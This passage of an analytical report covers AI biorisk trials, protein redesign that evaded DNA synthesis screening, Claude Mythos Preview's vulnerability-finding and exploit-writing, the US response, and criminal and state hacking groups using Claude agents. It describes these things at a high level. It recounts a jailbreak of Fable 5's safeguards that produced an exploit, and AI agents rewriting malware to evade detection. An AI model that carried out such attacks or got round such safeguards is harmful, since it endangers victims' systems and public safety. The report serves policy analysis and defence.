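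In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They found that models quickly reached top scores on most published tests. They argued that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous because no written test captures the complications of laboratory work. They thought the VCT was more informative than the other tests because it deliberately asks about practical knowledge.

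Their second complaint was secrecy. Four of the eight companies had published nothing about any biological testing, and those that had often left out details that would not have helped an attacker. Ho and Berg gave Anthropic's planning trial as an example. The level Anthropic called significant danger was five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25 percent, which put the level at 125 percent, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could go above 100. If they couldn't, no model could have reached it. The lower limit did make sense, at 70 percent, since people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent.

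Ho and Berg also thought the tests did not resolve the objection of the most sceptical experts, who argue that an attacker needs manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory. They still concluded that Anthropic had been largely justified. The tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to build a weapon, but they made the possibility too plausible to dismiss.

This is a reasonable defence of a temporary precaution but a less satisfactory one of a permanent rule. Once every new model gets top marks on the rule-out tests, the safeguards will stay on whatever the true risk is, unless harder tests justify removing them. In July 2025 few companies were running such tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of how much its model helped people, though OpenAI had run one on GPT-4 the year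 before.

### Can a chatbot explain laboratory skill?

Much of the reassurance about biology depended on the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that this reassurance was false. They wrote the paper for RAND, whose earlier study had found that the chatbots of 2023 did not improve attack plans. They released a first version in June 2025 and the final one in December.

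Brent and McKelvey argued that so-called tacit knowledge consists of many separate abilities, and that a chatbot could teach most of them because someone can put them into words. Their main example was Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who built a bomb using information from the internet. His notes show him choosing between methods and repeatedly solving unexpected problems. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's account of their paper, they considered his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require.

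Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024, including one with open weights, about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They reported that all three gave accurate guidance and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The conversations show that the models could explain the work, but not whether a novice could have followed the explanation. The Breivik case also complicates an argument about AI, because he learned without a chatbot. If his case shows that untrained people can acquire difficult skills from the internet, the danger is greater than many experts thought, but AI adds less to it. His success also doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.

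Anthropic had some evidence of its own that beginners could cope in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight people carried out basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. The trial was too small and its tasks too simple to settle much, so Anthropic helped to pay for a larger one.

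### The Active Site trial

That trial took place between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Earlier studies comparing chatbots with the internet had found no significant gain, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) noted, but they had mostly tested written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how well people did the practical work.

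The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. All received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants could work up to four hours a day over 39 days.

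Participants had five tasks, which together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced was harmless. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and making the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. The judges did not know who had used AI.

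The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. The researchers had planned for a large effect, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted one.

| Completed all three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by the panel | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

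The difference of one person is not statistically significant. The tasks were much harder than expected, and AI did not noticeably change how many people finished them.

The secondary results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). That difference would be significant on its own, but it is one of several comparisons. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases.

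After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent chance that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

So few participants completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the increase. The trial is therefore good evidence against the huge effect its planners assumed, but weak evidence against a doubling of the completion rate.

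Five people completed the central tasks without AI, which partly supports Brent and McKelvey's argument that untrained people can learn such skills from the internet. But they did each task separately, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. They also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing.

The result shows that Anthropic's and OpenAI's written tests were a poor guide to what a beginner could do, but it does not show that the companies were wrong to act. They decided months before Hong and colleagues published, and the trial does not rule out moderate uplift, which might matter a great deal for a weapon that could start an epidemic.

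### Why models that beat experts helped novices so little

The written tests measured what a model knew, while the Active Site trial measured what people managed to do with that knowledge, so the two results are compatible. The gap between them is still large, and it looks larger when the trial is compared with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which 57 novices worked on biology problems, including the VCT, at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

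Part of the reason is probably that novices can score on a written question by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they must understand the answer well enough to act on it.

A lack of physical skill is the most obvious explanation for the rest. A chatbot can describe what healthy cells look like, but a beginner may still fail to recognise them. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work.

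However, this explanation does not fit all the results. The researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on hands-on skill, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. People found assembling DNA much harder, and some of their trouble came from bad information, as the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

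Machines may eventually do the laboratory work that people lack the manual skill to do. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an AI model that wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. This was a single demonstration in an equipped laboratory, but it involved one of the tasks that Active Site's novices found hardest.

The novices may also have used the models badly. The experts who write the questions in tests such as the VCT know the right terms and what information to include. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the VCT, 172 of the 279 questions need an image, yet 40 percent of the people with AI in the Active Site trial never showed a model a picture of their work. In July 2025, while the trial was running, SecureBio's specialists found that ChatGPT agent could design DNA fragments almost perfectly. Their task was different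 from the trial's, but the result suggests that some of the ability the novices needed already existed and that the novices did not know how to use it.

One result seems to count against this. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. But people who were struggling may have asked for help more often, which would hide any benefit. The number of questions someone asks is also a poor measure of how good the questions are.

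The age of the models matters too. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025. They had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Newer models know more and make fewer mistakes in planning. In a later planning trial by Anthropic, also covered in *Section 2*, people made an average of 6.6 critical errors with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Such improvements could make a large difference if novices struggled to assemble DNA because they had the wrong sequences, but little difference if they struggled because they lacked manual skill.

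The three explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers could test them by repeating the trial with one change at a time.

| Explanation | Change to the trial | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of physical skill | Teach everyone basic laboratory technique first | AI now gives a clear advantage |
| Poor use of the models | Give one AI group weeks of training in using the same models | The trained group does better than the untrained one |
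| Older models | Repeat the original trial with current models | The gap between AI and internet only grows |

Such trials would have to be large. If only 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could use fewer people if they counted the steps each person completed, but someone could complete more steps without producing a virus.

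Even a perfect trial with novices could miss the people whom AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent made a similar point. OpenAI partly allowed for this by preparing safeguards against misuse by experts as well. But its "High" threshold concerns novices, and Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold covers people with only a basic technical education, so a trial could place a model below both thresholds even if the model was already useful to a graduate student.

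### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Active Site gave its participants everything they needed, whereas a real attacker might have to get past DNA synthesis screening. Suppliers use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that people could use specialised AI protein-design tools to evade this software.

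The software works rather like a plagiarism checker, which catches copied sentences but may miss a good paraphrase. Horvitz and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, used AI to rewrite a known toxin in thousands of ways that might preserve its function. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the rewritten versions got past existing filters. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues were more cautious in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, writing that some of the tools they tested could not reliably detect such sequences.

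The researchers treated the problem like a zero-day vulnerability in software. They told DNA suppliers and the makers of screening tools in confidence, helped them develop a patch, and published the study in *Science* in October 2025, after the patch was in use. The patched tools caught an average of 97 percent of the versions most likely to work as the original toxin does. The researchers estimated this likelihood by computer, so the study does not show how many versions would have been toxic.

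A later study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four of the repaired tools on short fragments of redesigned sequences. Two of them reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 letters of DNA, which is better than the standard in US guidance, and upgrades improved the other two. The study still called for new methods, because the current ones depend on comparing sequences with known threats. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre likewise thought it would be much harder to predict which entirely new proteins might do harm.

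The repair was a success for defenders, who found the flaw before any known attacker used it. But it protects only against orders that a supplier screens, and screening was still voluntary in the United States. General-purpose models are also gaining some of the capabilities that Horvitz worried about in specialised tools. Claude Mythos Preview could design DNA that would evade screening or DNA that would assemble correctly, but could not reliably design DNA that did both (*Section 2*).

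## Claude Mythos and the response to AI hacking ability, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because of its skill at hacking. In the final of DARPA's contest eight months earlier, AI systems had found and repaired flaws but were not required to exploit them. Mythos Preview could find a flaw and write a working exploit for it, often without human help.

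### What Anthropic reported

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that, in about a month of tests at Anthropic, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. Many of the flaws were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

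The researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test them and wrote a report. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered out trivial findings.

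A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but the total is a fairer measure of the price because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The greatest change from earlier models was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is direct evidence that the model can help non-experts, although software engineers know far more about computers than most people, and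 Anthropic chose which examples to publish.

The model found a flaw in software that isolates a cloud service's customers from one another, but it could not write a working exploit for it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that would probably be hard to use in an attack. Most of the published examples were memory errors, which software can confirm automatically, so the results may not carry over to flaws that are harder to verify.

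Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues attributed its hacking ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, a company that makes a model better at programming will also make it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

### How far outsiders could check the findings

More than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish them. It published hashes of some of them instead. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a document. Anyone can use these hashes later to confirm that Anthropic had the findings in April and that nobody has changed them since, but not to judge how serious the flaws were.

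Anthropic relied on security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if the rest were similar, the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic sent the most serious-looking flaws for review first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

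A larger check showed that the model was very good at finding real flaws but noticeably worse at judging their severity than the April sample had suggested. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) covered 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Six independent security firms had examined most of them, and Anthropic had examined the rest. They found that 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent were high or critical, so the model had overrated about three in ten of the real flaws.

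### Project Glasswing and the shortage of patches

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, through a programme it described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

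Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos for two reasons. It expected other developers, perhaps including careless ones, to reach the same level of hacking ability soon, and it wanted defenders to fix important software before then. It also had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had found 400 of them, along with 1,600 lesser bugs. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The partners mostly produced their totals themselves, and Anthropic did not publish a check on them like the one for open-source software.

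Repairs came much more slowly. The table follows the flaws that Anthropic itself found in more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Serious open-source flaws, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Examined by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

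Maintainers had patched 14 percent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The share was bound to be low at first because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Many maintainers are volunteers, and patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average.

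Anthropic concluded that people's capacity to verify, report and patch flaws now limited progress more than finding them did. Slow patching had already limited how much DARPA's contest could help defenders. An attacker with a similar model could also find many of the same flaws before anyone fixes them.

### What the British tests added

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had no model to sell, tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out an attack from beginning to end, an ability that counts of flaws cannot measure. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

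The institute also ran the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

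In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

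The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once inside. It said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended network. This finding is narrower than April's headlines suggested, but many organisations have weak defences.

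### Was the ability overstated?

The first objection was that only a small group could test the model. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and with how much human help. Others later pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests, and that its release had not caused a catastrophe.

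Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) addressed these doubts by separating the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them, which the announcement had treated together. For exploits, the group combined about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

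Epoch AI was much less sure that the model itself was a great advance in finding flaws. It counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found 142 percent more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic also paid for a great deal of searching in those months. If a company finds 10 flaws by spending $10,000 on an older model, and then 100 flaws by spending $100,000 on a new one, the count rises tenfold even though the new model may be no better.

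The sceptics' best evidence came from curl, a code library for transferring data that is among the most heavily checked software in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it, which makes it a good test of what Mythos Preview could add. The new model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found flaws at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. However, curl is a single project with few flaws left to find.

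The security startup AISLE provided a second piece of evidence, which is harder to interpret. It claimed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much code the small models had to search.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told viewers in April that Mythos Preview could break into "almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew that claim in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. He said that phones such as the iPhone have very strong protection, and that Anthropic had not shown that its model could combine enough flaws to get into every fully updated system. He was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities more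 generally.

Wiblin's strongest evidence on the other side came from Firefox. Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it had new search software and Opus 4.6. It fixed 423 in April, including the 271 found in its work with Mythos Preview. Wiblin concluded that the search software and the new model had both made a large difference. Comparing the same program over a few months is better than comparing different companies, but it does not settle Epoch AI's question either, because nobody has published what Mozilla's searches cost each month.

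Wiblin also argued that the sceptics' facts, if true, were more alarming than reassuring, because if cheaper models could find the same flaws, more attackers could too. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, similarly thought that Mythos Preview roughly fitted the existing trend but that the trend had reached a dangerous level. This is right for someone deciding how fast to install patches, since that decision depends on what AI can do and hardly at all on which model did it first.

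The dispute matters more for deciding whether to withhold a model. If older models can find most of the same flaws, keeping Mythos Preview from the public does little to stop attackers finding them. Withholding it does more to delay attackers in exploiting flaws, because public evidence shows it has a lead of several months in that skill. Despite its doubts, Epoch AI expected that making such abilities widely available would force people to patch much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

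### The order, the release and the ban

By May the White House had its own response ready, an executive order on testing AI models for hacking ability. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned that morning, worried that voluntary reviews could turn into compulsory licensing. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

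The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order did not authorise compulsory licensing. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing scheme. The Treasury would lead a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

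The 2023 order listed weapons and cyberattack as separate reasons to watch a model. The 2026 order covers models based only on their hacking ability and does not mention biology.

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a few trusted partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered when users asked Fable 5 about hacking or sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

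On 22 May Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. Eighteen days later it judged that its own were strong enough. In the month before the launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Testers inside and outside the company, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

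Three days after the release, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government gave no details of its concern, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

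Anthropic later gave its version of the cause of the order in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, wrote that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently helped to trigger the order.

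If those tests were sound, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and banning two American models could not stop them from getting it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government never published a different account, so there is little to weigh against it.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country, according to GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models*, which summarised a New York Times report.

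According to Lutnick, as quoted in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often. The government's response also affected OpenAI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

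### Had the policies of 2023 left a procedure?

In the technical report that accompanied Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The version then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but still none for cyberattack.

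The original policy of September 2023 had covered this case better, because its ASL-3 threshold included cyberattacks. Nobody can be sure that Mythos Preview would have reached that threshold, which required harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. But Anthropic would have struggled to rule it out, because it estimated that existing cybercrime cost perhaps $500 billion a year and warned that the spread of such models could have severe effects on economies and public safety. In October 2024, Anthropic weakened this part of the policy by moving cyber operations to a category of abilities that "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

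When Trump revoked the 2023 order, developers no longer had to report their hacking tests to the government. Officials would have known more about Mythos Preview if that requirement had stayed, but the order gave them no power to delay a release. OpenAI, by contrast, kept a cyber threshold, so it had a rule to apply when GPT-5.5 arrived.

The first policies were written with models like Claude Mythos in mind, and some of their provisions would have applied to it. Later versions dropped much of this material. Testing survived best, as the British institute had tracked AI hacking since 2023 and its American counterpart had agreements to test models before release. But neither country had a rule for turning a test result into a decision, with a named official to make it, a standard of evidence and a way for the developer to object.

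Anthropic could manage without such a rule in April because it chose to be more careful than any policy required. ASL-3 would have allowed it to release the model with strong safeguards, but it held the model back altogether. The lack of a rule caused more problems in June, when the company and the government disagreed. The Commerce Department used export controls, so Anthropic needed a licence ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing. Export controls are meant to keep goods and technology from foreigners, but in this case Americans lost access too.

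Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted this on 26 May, warning that without an orderly process the government would act hastily when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach. Rinehart called the result "an ad hoc licensing regime", and Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compared the situation to a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator.

There are good reasons for the government to be able to stop a release quickly. Its testing scheme was only ten days old and not due until August, it may have had information that it could not publish, and a suspension is easier to reverse than a serious attack. But these reasons do not explain why officials acted without first checking whether other public models could do the same thing, which Anthropic says it tested within days.

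Anthropic began to draft a standard for that kind of check only after the ban. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed to score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right.

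Anthropic already had a written threshold and working classifiers for biology. It relied on the same kind of classifier to release Fable 5, so a safeguard it first used against biological weapons became one of its main defences against hacking.

Anthropic has since made the two-part release its normal practice. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. In October Anthropic opened a three-level access scheme through which security professionals can apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions.

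## Misuse reported by developers and governments in 2026

Attackers could cause harm in 2026 without the most powerful models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic caught spies, extortionists and a political activist using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models to break into organisations. It found nobody using its stronger models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, for hacking. The safeguards on the stronger models may have kept attackers away, or the weaker models may have been good enough for them.

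Anthropic's September report on those months also describes five cases of possible biological misuse, so it is the closest thing to a single-source record of both dangers. Anthropic could count stolen records in the cyber cases, but in the biology cases it found research it considered risky and no victims.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable, and it warned that they were not typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) took a wider view, studying 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods.

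Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds of the whole group (560) wanted help writing malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second six months.

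Guru and colleagues calculated the score by adding marks for profile, the model's contribution and impact, so the share of medium-risk accounts could have risen without any additional victims. Someone who gets 9 out of 10 for profile, 9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, because there is no sign that they ever used the malicious software they built, scores 18 out of 30, which looks fairly serious. Multiplying the marks would give zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that they would notice such people before an attack, which is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but the score does not measure damage.

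Better detection may also explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledged. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and people who take an attack further probably leave more detail behind. But the attackers' requests did change, as they were starting to use AI during break-ins as well as before them. In the second six months, use of Claude to find user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9 percent, while use of it to develop attack tools fell by 12 percent.

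An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28) and accounted for about 8 percent of its variation. Guru and colleagues concluded that skill is a poor guide to how much an attacker gains from AI. This fits the idea that AI helps unskilled people do dangerous work, but the study had no data from before AI to show that skill used to matter more.

### A Russian-linked spying operation

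The most extensive case in the September report concerns a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. One of its operators spoke Russian, and Anthropic thought the evidence was consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It mostly went after targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drone parts.

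GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from researching its targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Claude itself sometimes ran commands on victims' systems. People still chose each target, but otherwise mainly adjusted the AI agents' instructions.

GTG-20006 also used AI to keep its malware hidden. When security products start detecting a group's malware, defenders normally gain some time because the group has to build something new. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for detection and rewrite the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Anthropic wrote that capable attackers could now do this faster than defenders could respond, "at least in theory". The concern is reasonable, but the statement is not a measurement of whether attackers were outpacing defenders.

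The group's confirmed thefts included email records from at least eight organisations, one of them a national prosecutor's office. They also included the complete development software for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

The eight email thefts are a better guide to the damage in this case than the larger figures. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described a campaign that "hit more than 20 government and defense organizations", but Anthropic's own figure of more than 20 included organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or scouting.

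Outsiders can check the GTG-20006 case more easily than GTG-1002, the Chinese-linked operation of 2025. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of its 2026 cases. Critics had complained that these were missing the year before. Microsoft had also described one of GTG-20006's methods in July, two months before Anthropic's report.

### The extortion cases

Criminals used AI in much the same way to steal data and demand money. Anthropic disrupted several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for threatening to publish what it steals. The suspected affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though they may not have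 copied them all.

Some affiliates broke into software suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers. One break-in exposed data from about 200 organisations. The attackers also collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, the digital passes that keep users logged in, from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work", a larger role than the 80 to 90 percent it had estimated for GTG-1002, though it gave no percentage this time.

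A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same person then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never succeeded.

These sums are the criminal's demands and do not measure the victim's losses. A company that refuses to pay the ransom may still spend a great deal on repairs, and it is hard to put a price on the exposure of its customers' private data.

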